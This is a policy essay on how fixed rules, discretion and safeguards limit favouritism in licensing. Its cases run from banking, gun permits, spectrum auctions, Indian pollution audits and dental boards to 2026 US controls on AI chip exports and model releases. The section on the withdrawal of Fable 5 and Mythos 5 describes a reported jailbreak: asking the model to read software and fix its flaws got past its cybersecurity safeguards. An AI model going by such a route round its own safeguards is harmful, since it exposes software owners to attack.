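Bodenhorn (2017), in *Opening Access*, comes closer to measuring favouritism by checking how many founding directors of New York banks had political careers. More than a third of the directors of the earliest banks served in the state assembly. That share had fallen to a fifth by the early 1830s, and to less than an eighth 20 years after the 1838 reform. It fell about as fast before the reform as after, so the reform may explain little of the decline. However, Bodenhorn (2021), in *The Political Distribution of Economic Privilege in Van Buren's New York*, finds that Van Buren's coalition had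 reversed a long trend towards wider access until it lost power, which suggests that access wouldn't automatically have kept widening without reform. A director's political career is also only a rough sign of favouritism, since rich and prominent men often held both bank directorships and political office.

The comptroller kept some discretion because he decided which other states' bonds to accept. Investors holding a doubtful state's bonds had a reason to court him. But his approval helped every bank that owned those bonds, so it was a poor way to favour any one of them.

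### Failures and losses

New York's free banks mostly didn't deserve free banking's reputation for fraud and collapse. In *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era* (1983), Rolnick and Weber traced 449 free banks in the state up to 1863. 160 closed, but only 34 are known to have paid noteholders less than face value. Noteholders lost about $597,000 in total, more than half of it from 15 banks that failed before October 1841, within about three and a half years of the original law. By Dwyer's figures, noteholders lost 4% of the value of all free banks' notes in 1842, but less than 0.1% in any year after 1848.

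The banks that legislators had picked were hardly safer. Since 1829, banks with new or renewed charters had paid into an insurance scheme called the Safety Fund. Clement (2010), in *An Antebellum Lesson*, reports that ten of its members made claims after the panic of 1837. Four failed in 1841 alone, with claims of over $1.7 million against a fund of $572,000. The state issued bonds to cover the shortfall, and creditors had been paid in full by the end of 1847. But noteholders who couldn't wait often had to sell their notes at 30–50% below face value.

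New York seems to have lost little safety by giving up discretion, because its legislators had rarely used it to pick safe bankers. Some other states did much worse with similar rules.

Michigan passed a free banking law in 1837 that accepted land mortgages and personal guarantees as security. At one bank, inspectors opened boxes supposedly full of silver and found a layer of coins on top of lead and nails. Dwyer estimates that Michigan's noteholders lost 30% to 60% of their notes' face value. Rolnick and Weber think such losses have been exaggerated, citing a January 1839 report in which officials expected all but two of more than 20 failed banks to pay in full. Dwyer's estimate is more convincing because it draws on a later report of what noteholders received, and because land sold for far less than its appraised value when many banks closed at once.

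Illinois copied New York's improved rule, which valued bonds at the lower of face value and market price. A bank that bought a safe bond above face value got no additional notes for the higher price, so banks had a reason to buy cheaper, riskier bonds. Dwyer suggests this may be why many banks in Illinois and Wisconsin held the bonds of southern states, whose prices collapsed when the Civil War began. Between October 1860 and April 1862, 80 of about 100 free banks in Illinois failed. The rule had prevented one kind of fraud but had also given many banks a reason to take the same risk.

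*Free Bank Failures* (Jaremski, 2010) finds that almost 30% of 872 free banks across the country failed to pay their noteholders in full, and attributes this mainly to the rule that notes be backed by bonds. *Bank Deregulation, Competition and Economic Growth* (Ager and Spargoli, 2013) estimates the effect of free banking laws by comparing counties in states that adopted them at different times or not at all, including neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. It finds that free banking more than doubled the proportion of banks that failed, but also brought more new banks and raised output per person by about 20%. So the fixed rules made banking less safe on average, but wider access to credit may well have been worth more than the losses.

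### Permits to carry guns

Mistakes matter more with gun permits than they did with banknotes, because a wrongly issued permit can lead to a death. When officials had discretion over these permits, officers in New York City sold approvals and the sheriff of Santa Clara County favoured donors. Under fixed rules, a donor with a clean record doesn't need the sheriff's help, because a stranger with the same record must also get a permit. The case that such rules reduce favouritism rests mainly on this reasoning, not on before-and-after measurements. Officials can still take bribes to ignore a disqualifying record.

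In *Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down New York's special-need test because it did not fit the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. The Court did not weigh corruption against violence. The majority said in a footnote that the ruling did not cast doubt on rule-based systems that require a background check or safety training. It also warned that applicants could challenge long delays or excessive fees, which would otherwise let officials refuse people without saying so.

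New York then passed a law requiring 18 hours of training and evidence of "good moral character". A federal appeals court upheld the character requirement, so officials there still exercise judgement.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether rule-based permits increase violence. In 1997 the economists John Lott and David Mustard claimed that these permits reduce it, because criminals fear armed victims. Using county data from 1977 to 1992, they estimated that murders fell by nearly 8% after states adopted rule-based permits. A National Research Council panel reviewed this work in 2004 and found that small changes in the method or the years covered could reverse the results. The panel concluded that the evidence did not show an effect in either direction, although one member dissented from the conclusion about murder.

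Crack cocaine drove up violence in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and many of the worst-hit cities were in states with strict permit laws, so states with looser laws looked good by comparison. In 2019 John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber tried to find fairer comparisons. They matched each state that adopted a rule-based law with a weighted mix of states without one that had a similar earlier crime record. Ten years after adoption, violent crime was 13–15% higher than in the mix. Critics object to how this method selects and weights the comparison states. Still, most of the better recent studies point towards more violence, and the research organisation RAND now gives its highest evidence rating to the conclusion that these laws increase gun homicides.

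Supporters reply that permit holders seldom commit violent crimes. That may be true, but a legally carried gun can be stolen. In a 2022 study of 47 large cities, Donohue and three colleagues estimated that after states loosened their laws, gun thefts rose by about 35% and police solved a smaller share of violent crimes.

These estimates also don't isolate the value of officials' judgement, because rule-based permits change who carries guns and greatly increase how many people do. The details of the rule seem to matter too. A 2022 study led by Mitchell Doucette linked the switch to a rise of about 9.5% in gun assaults, and rates were higher where people convicted of violent misdemeanours could get permits. A stricter rule might therefore recover some of the lost safety without giving officials more discretion.

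### From hearings to auctions

The United States has tried three ways of deciding who may use a radio frequency. For decades the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) compared rival applicants for broadcasting licences at hearings, using loose criteria such as local ownership and programme plans. Commissioners could justify almost any choice among respectable applicants, so political connections could easily influence the decision.

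In 1981 Congress allowed the FCC to use lotteries for some licences. Winners were now chosen by chance rather than influence, but the licences were free, which attracted speculators, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for mobile phone licences. In 1989 one group that had won the Cape Cod licence sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, more than 30 years after the economist Ronald Coase had proposed selling frequencies, and the FCC held the first in 1994.

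An auction leaves little room for favouritism because the highest bidder must win, and the losers can check the bids. But a bid measures what a licence is worth to the bidder, not the harm the bidder might do to others. Suppose a licence to run a hazardous plant would earn $10 million before safety costs. A careful firm that spends $3 million on safety can bid up to $7 million. A careless firm that spends nothing on safety and doesn't expect to pay for its accidents can bid up to $10 million, so the auction would tend to select the more dangerous operator.

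Radio largely avoids this problem, because the main hazard is interference with other users, and the FCC controls it with technical limits that apply to whoever wins the auction. For a more dangerous activity, the government could test every firm first and let only those that pass bid. Officials couldn't then choose among the firms that passed, but they might still be tempted to pass an unsafe one.

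### What judgement can add

The best evidence for discretion comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at one group of plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. Those plants complied with the pollution limits only slightly more than the others.

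The extra visits did little because they mostly went to plants that were not extreme polluters. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections it chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. An earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), found that inspections in the group with random visits cost plants about half as much on average, because fewer of them reached the extreme polluters, which bear most of the cost of regulation.

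The threefold figure comes from simulations with a model based partly on the experiment, so it is less certain than the direct finding that random visits achieved little. The study also concerns where to send inspectors, not who should get a licence, though both decisions depend on spotting danger that a simple rule would miss. The regulator could spot such danger even with poor information about pollution, a problem examined in a separate experiment with auditors in Gujarat. But while nobody can steer a truly random inspection, officials with discretion over inspections can use it to protect friends, as apparently happened at politically connected firms in China.

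### When is a rule safer?

If a fixed rule misses many dangerous applicants whom an honest official would catch, it takes a lot of favouritism to make the rule the safer choice. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a licence and 100 of them are dangerous. A rule that refuses anyone with a criminal conviction lets 40 of the 100 through. An honest official who applies the same rule but also reads police reports and talks to references lets only 10 through.

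Now suppose that the official approves a share *f* of applicants as a favour, without checking them, and that these people are no more or less dangerous than the rest. If *h* is the share of dangerous applicants that an honest official misses and *r* is the share that the rule misses, the two systems are equally safe when

*f* = (*r* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

Here *h* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.4, so *f* is one-third. The official is safer than the rule as long as fewer than a third of applicants get favours, and a third would be an extraordinary level of corruption.

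But applicants who expect a refusal have the most reason to seek a favour. If only dangerous people whom the official would have refused get favours, it takes only 30 of them, or 3% of all applicants, to raise the number of dangerous licence holders from 10 to 40. In New York City, Lichtenstein's clients alone made up roughly 1% of applicants. Who gets favours therefore matters at least as much as how common favours are.

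A government can also combine the two systems by letting officials refuse people who pass the rule but never approve people who fail it. A favoured applicant then escapes the official's extra checks but still has to pass the rule. If favours go to a cross-section of applicants, the three systems compare as follows:

| Share of applicants who get favours | Dangerous people licensed: rule only | Official who can ignore the rule | Official who can only add refusals |
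|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 40 | 19 | 13 |
| One-third | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 25 |

The combined system never licenses a larger number of dangerous people than the rule alone, however many favours the official grants. But it works only if someone outside the official's control checks that each applicant satisfies the rule. It also doesn't protect safe applicants without connections, whom a corrupt official can still refuse or threaten to refuse unless they pay.

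## Do independent testers, published reasons and courts limit favouritism?

Governments have used independent testers to check that applicants meet a safety rule. They have tried outside supervision, published reasons, deadlines and courts to protect safe applicants from unfair refusals and indefinite delays. The evidence for independent testers is much better than the evidence for the other measures.

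### Auditors who need the next job

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, began requiring factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. An audit firm visited in three seasons, measured the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the firm, as companies commonly do with their financial auditors.

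The court had added some safeguards. For example, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke its certificate for a false report. But the firm still depended on the factory for its income. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains why this led to false results. A factory that dislikes a report can hire another auditor next time, or agree on the contents with the auditor before paying. Strict auditors therefore lose clients to lenient ones.

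A false audit is also cheaper, because an auditor who has agreed the readings in advance doesn't have to take any. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but factories reported paying 24,000 on average. An auditor who did all the work at that price would have lost 16,000 rupees.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to retest a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the retests.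 The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also retested some of the plants audited under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys. Most of those readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The retests found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit.

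Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 80%, to roughly 5%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and under the new system the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, a 28% reduction according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the smaller fall in air pollution could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest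 penalties for extreme polluters, so other plants had less to fear from an honest report. The average fall also depends on a few very high readings, and shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1%.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no retests, and a reputation for leniency would still win auditors work if they weren't assigned at random. There is some separate evidence for paying auditors for accuracy, because reported pollution in the new system jumped just as the bonuses began, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

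The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that almost any reform would have looked good. The objection is fair about the size of the effect, since a country with fairly honest auditors has less to gain. It is less persuasive as a reason to ignore the result, because applicants in many industries choose and pay their own testers.

A more serious limit is that officials can ignore an honest report. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator gave the audits only a cursory look, and manufacturers went to court to have them scrapped, arguing that they were useless. In 2010 the High Court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to act on them, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

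Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software picks the auditor, and the factory pays a fixed price. India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, but if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*. The official must record reasons and get a senior officer's approval. The rules leave fees to later government guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), so they don't settle who will pay the auditor.

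### Dentists against teeth whiteners

Honest test results are also of limited use if the applicant's competitors make the decision. By law, six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. By 2003, non-dentists in the state had begun whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers.

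From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop. Many warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, although the state's dental law didn't mention whitening. The board also suggested that shopping malls evict the whiteners, who soon stopped offering the service in North Carolina. The Federal Trade Commission took action against the board and rejected its safety argument, citing plentiful evidence that the procedure was safe, according to the court opinion on FindLaw.

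The board replied that it was part of the state and so shared the immunity from federal antitrust law that American states have when they restrict competition as a matter of policy. In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. A board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is immune only if it is carrying out a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor can't work in the occupation, must have the power to veto or change decisions, and must actually examine their substance rather than merely be able to. The Court was concerned that people in the dentists' position easily confuse their own interests with the public's, though it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

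The ruling let states keep boards run by practitioners, as long as somebody supervised them. The National Association of Attorneys General describes laws that Maryland, Mississippi, Montana, Ohio and Tennessee passed to provide this supervision. Mississippi created a commission made up of the governor, the secretary of state and the attorney general. Ohio gave the job to an office under the governor, which must publish its decisions.

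A supervisor with no stake in a profession may also know too little about it to recognise a real danger. Oklahoma's attorney general, for example, began reviewing decisions by the medical, dental and other professional boards. Wolters Kluwer's *Slower Crony Capitalism* observed that he was a lawyer whose first degree was in political science and communications.

Some of these supervisors can't examine the decisions in which personal favouritism is most likely. Ohio's office doesn't review disciplinary action against a licence holder, or the refusal of a licence to somebody who hasn't met the legal requirements. Mississippi's law (also on FindLaw) excludes individual disciplinary cases too. This supervision might stop a board from shutting out a group of competitors, but it won't catch a board that lets a dangerous colleague keep practising. Allensworth found boards doing this in her study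 of licensing boards.

There is little evidence yet of what the ruling achieved. Mississippi's secretary of state took credit for helping to reduce 57 regulations through the new commission, according to an award nomination published by NASS (2022), the national association of secretaries of state. One change let pharmacy technicians train on the job instead of obtaining a national certificate. The nomination is not a neutral source, and the count doesn't show whether prices fell or more people entered these occupations.

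Dentists have kept control of their boards. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* found that ten years after the ruling no state had reduced the share of dental board seats reserved for the profession, which averaged about 85%. Three states had added seats for practitioners, and Texas had cut its public members from five to two. The foundation, which sues governments over such rules, exaggerates when it says these boards violate the Court's standards, because a board may consist entirely of dentists if it is properly supervised.

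Lawsuits haven't put much pressure on boards either. Boards won many of the early cases, and the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of licensing, says that antitrust claims are hard to pursue unless a government agency brings them. No study appears to have examined whether the ruling changed wages, prices or the number of people entering licensed work.

### Licences with an expiry date

Legislators can also make a licensing law expire unless they renew it. About 36 American states have passed such "sunset" laws since the 1970s, usually with a review before each renewal. *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases over 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. It links only two of them to a sunset review. Both were in Colorado, which stopped licensing funeral directors in 1981 and egg candlers, who check eggs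 by holding them up to a light, in 1994. Courts ended two of the other licences. In four of the eight cases, somebody soon tried to bring the licence back.

Most reviewers recommended keeping the licence, and when they didn't, legislators usually ignored them. Hawaii's auditor advised the state at least three times to stop regulating barbers and beauty workers, and the legislature voted each time to continue. Maryland's reviewers made the same recommendation about foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012. About half the states with sunset laws later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much time.

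Thornton and Timmons blame lobbying by licence holders, who fight repeal hard because they can lose more from it than they gained from the original law. A new licence usually exempts people already in the trade, so wages may not rise until some of them leave. Repeal lets newcomers in at once, so wages may fall immediately.

The reviews can be useful even though they rarely lead to repeal, because some licences deserve to survive and a review can uncover smaller abuses. CLEAR's *Sunset Reviews* reports that a review of Alabama's pharmacy board identified 14 significant issues, including discrepancies in fees, and that state examiners found unauthorised fees at the massage therapy board.

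Some states hold a "sunrise" review before they create a licence, when there are no licence holders to defend it. The Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses* (2022) collected 494 of these reviews from 15 states. Occupational associations had started at least 83% of them, and consumer advocates only 4%. The Show-Me Institute, citing the same research, says about 80% of the reviews did not recommend licensing, but legislators enacted licences twice as often as the reviewers advised. Both organisations campaign against licensing, so their reading of the reviews deserves some caution. Still, the pattern matches that of sunset reviews, which legislators were free to disregard.

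All of this concerns laws that expire. When an individual licence expires, officials have another chance to stop a holder who has become dangerous, but a corrupt official can also ask for a bribe or favour in return for renewing it.

### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

The case for published reasons, deadlines and appeals rests more on argument and individual examples than on measured effects. When officials publish their reasons, a rejected applicant can look for a similar applicant who succeeded and ask what the difference was. This works only if officials explain approvals as well as refusals, and publish enough of each file for a comparison.

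Requests for steel tariff exemptions were public and donors had no visible advantage, which is weak evidence that openness helps. But the dental board campaigned against teeth-whitening providers while subject to public records and open meetings laws. A separate commission had to approve the board's formal rules, but the board avoided that check by sending letters instead of making a rule. Published reasons also reveal little if the criteria are as vague as those at the old broadcasting hearings.

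Publication can also be dangerous. A laboratory's file might explain how to make a pathogen, and a power plant's file might show how to sabotage the plant. Officials could publish the decision and the test they applied, then let a judge or a reviewer with security clearance read the rest. But the public would have to trust the judge or reviewer, and an official hiding a favour would have a motive to call the file dangerous.

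Deadlines are meant to stop officials from refusing applications by never deciding them. Santa Clara County's sheriff had a deadline but still left ordinary gun permit applications pending, so there needs to be a consequence for missing one. Montana's law on licensing boards presumes that the state commissioner has approved a board's action if the commissioner gives no written decision within 30 days. For a dangerous activity, automatic approval would be reckless, because an official could help an unsafe friend by doing nothing, and automatic refusal would let the official harm a stranger just as easily. It would be safer to pass an overdue application to a second official or a court. Deadlines may also reduce safety even when officials meet them, as the problems with drugs approved just before FDA deadlines suggest.

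Courts are better at correcting unfair refusals than unfair approvals. A rejected applicant has a reason to sue, but when an office approves an unsafe applicant out of favouritism, neither of them has a reason to challenge the decision. Someone else, such as a neighbour or a competitor, needs the right to challenge it and enough information to suspect favouritism.

Courts have sometimes struck down rules that protected a whole trade. Utah required 2,000 hours of training from anyone who worked on hair, including a woman who had learned to braid it in Sierra Leone. In 2012 a federal judge called the requirement "wholly irrational" as applied to her, and the legislature exempted braiders the next year. Monks in Louisiana won a similar case against a rule that only funeral directors could sell coffins. But a federal court upheld much the same restriction in Oklahoma, so the outcome can depend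 on where the applicant sues.

Good procedure can also help a board win in court. When an auctioneer in Pennsylvania challenged the board that had penalised him for working without a licence, the court treated his case differently from the dentists' because the governor had appointed the board's members, a client had made the complaint, and the board had held a full hearing under an explicit law. These are sensible reasons to trust a decision, but a board that wanted to favour someone could meet most of these conditions.

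| Safeguard | Favouritism it addresses | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester chosen at random, paid centrally and rechecked | False passes for applicants who pay | Strong: a randomised experiment, though in one Indian state | Officials can ignore or overrule the results |
| Outside supervision of practitioner boards | Rules that shut out a trade's competitors | Weak: new laws, but little sign of changed outcomes | Often leaves out individual cases; supervisors may lack expertise |
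| Expiry dates and reviews of licensing laws | Licences that outlive their purpose | Moderate, and mostly discouraging: repeal is rare | Licence holders lobby, and legislators ignore the advice |
| Published reasons | Different treatment of similar applicants | Weak: mixed individual cases | Vague criteria can justify anything; publication may be dangerous |
| Deadlines | Delay for applicants without connections | Weak on favouritism; some evidence of a cost in safety | Officials may miss them or rush |
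| Appeal to a court | Unfair refusals and protectionist rules | Weak: individual cases with mixed results | Few people can or will challenge a favourable decision |

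## How has the United States used its power to permit AI chips and models?

Few of those safeguards applied when the United States used its power over AI chips and models in 2025 and 2026. Federal law requires a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, but not to release an AI model. Even so, in June 2026 the government made the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models it had just released, and asked its rival OpenAI to hold back another.

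### Chips for China

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The Commerce Department began restricting exports of these chips in 2022 to keep China from using them for advanced AI and military purposes, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). For the most powerful chips, officials applied a "presumption of denial", meaning they would normally refuse an application. This was a form of hazard control because it was based on what buyers might do with the chips.

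In April 2025 the second Trump administration extended the licence requirement to two weaker chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. In August it agreed to grant licences if the companies gave the government 15% of their revenue from selling the chips in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published any rule requiring the payment. The arrangement also raised very little money, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15% share would have come to $7.5 million at most.

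In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. Huang had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American companies out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips.

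Most of the rule's conditions concern the hazard. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must check each chip's performance and security. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers. This limits China's total computing power, although the limit rises with American sales. Another condition protects American buyers by barring exports that would reduce their supply.

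The government collects its 25% as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China. This route lets a laboratory check the chips and lets the government take a share without calling it an export tax.

### Does a payment reduce the hazard?

A chip can train the same military system whether or not its seller paid the US Treasury. A payment could reduce the danger indirectly, by raising the price so that Chinese companies buy fewer chips, or by funding defences against what they build. But a flat percentage is the same whether the chips are for a hospital or a weapons designer. And if Chinese demand exceeds the limit on shipments, the payment doesn't reduce the number of chips sold, and only moves part of the extra profit that the limit creates from the seller to the government.

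Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and costs $10,000 to make. Each chip the government allows earns the seller $20,000 without a charge, and $12,500 if the government charges 25% of the price. The charge helps by somewhat reducing the company's incentive to lobby for permission, but a large incentive remains.

The government has a financial reason to approve applications, even dangerous ones. At that price, refusing 100,000 chips would cost it $750 million. The problem is milder than it was with Giles Mompesson's inns, because the money goes to the Treasury rather than to the officials who decide.

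The best defence of the H200 sales is independent of the payment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, argued that controls should change with technology and that selling the H200 under conditions would strengthen American technology. Trump also refused to let Nvidia sell its better Blackwell chips, and the H200 is two generations behind the company's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Officials were therefore still restricting sales according to how powerful a chip was. They may have set the limit in the wrong place, but that wouldn't mean Nvidia bought the decision.

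### Who got the chips

Licensing records partly show how officials applied the January rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. About a quarter were for Tencent (150,000) and Alibaba (75,000), which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The New York Times found that other approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

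These approvals are hard to reconcile with the original purpose of the controls, but they suggest lax hazard control more than favouritism because the government offered Nvidia and AMD the same terms. Favouritism towards the whole industry is more plausible. The Straits Times says the H200 decision highlighted Huang's strong personal relationship with Trump. When Huang resigned in November 2026 over reports about his personal conduct, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days after he left.

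House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. There are also questions about the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Commerce agents had investigated the company for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November. No proof of a favour has emerged so far in either case.

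None of the approved chips had shipped to China by May, and Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the government's 25% share applied to all of those sales, it would have come to about $600 million.

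On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter, so China's own restrictions may now be limiting its supply as much as American restrictions are. The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. The January rule and its 25% tariff remain, but the tariff raises no money from Nvidia while the halt lasts. Leaders of both parties in Congress want the annual defence bill to include tighter limits on chip sales.

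### An order that disclaims licensing

The government became involved in model releases after Anthropic said in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding software security flaws that releasing it widely would be too risky. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first. By early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

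On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that joined could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company got it, and could work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next.

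The order says that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This is the administration's clearest denial that developers need its approval. The White House summary issued with it, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead in AI.

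But the denial only means that the framework itself can't be the legal basis for a licence. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. A further clause prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order, so a company that officials treated unfairly under the framework would need some other legal ground to sue.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

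In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block most requests about cybersecurity and biology. It offered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations. At 5:21pm on 12 June Anthropic received a government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

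An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and Amazon had apparently reported one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that this justified a recall. The company said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, this exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. Anthropic also said that the government had helped to test the safeguards before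 the launch.

Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and a planned share sale at stake, so its account isn't neutral. Its main technical claim is also less decisive than it looks, because a demonstration on easy flaws shows that somebody got past the safeguard but doesn't show the worst that the same trick could do with a model this capable. Anthropic replied that the trick was narrow and that nobody had found a general one, but conceded that somebody probably would.

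The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had been unavailable for less than three weeks.

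It isn't clear exactly what Anthropic did to satisfy the Commerce Department. The company said it would let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and assign staff to work on the government's concerns. It also proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The Cato Institute says that Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean security or something broader.

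### OpenAI waits for a green light

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to open it to everyone but limited the release at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

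Accounts differ on how much say officials had in choosing the first users of GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the government approved the partners. The German broadcaster DW calls them "vetted". Sharing a list with officials who can object to it may amount to seeking their approval, but a company that only informs the government still makes the choice itself.

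For Mythos 5, the government's role was more definite. Anthropic said it was restoring access for "the approved set of providers".

Early access could be valuable. A bank that can search its own software with the best model has a head start over one that must wait, and a security company gains a similar advantage in competing for clients. Many organisations could probably use such a model safely, but only some get it, so choosing among them is like choosing which of 20 safe firms get five permits. Anthropic had previously made the choice alone for Mythos. A company can have favourites too, but unlike the government, it can't regulate the firms it leaves out.

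### A framework nobody can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the order had called for officials to design the framework with developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing in early August.

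Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen its framework for testing AI models or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing a model with foreign governments.

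There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published hacking test could show attackers what to look for, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. Those reasons don't apply to the deadlines, the method for choosing trusted partners, or how a developer can contest a decision.

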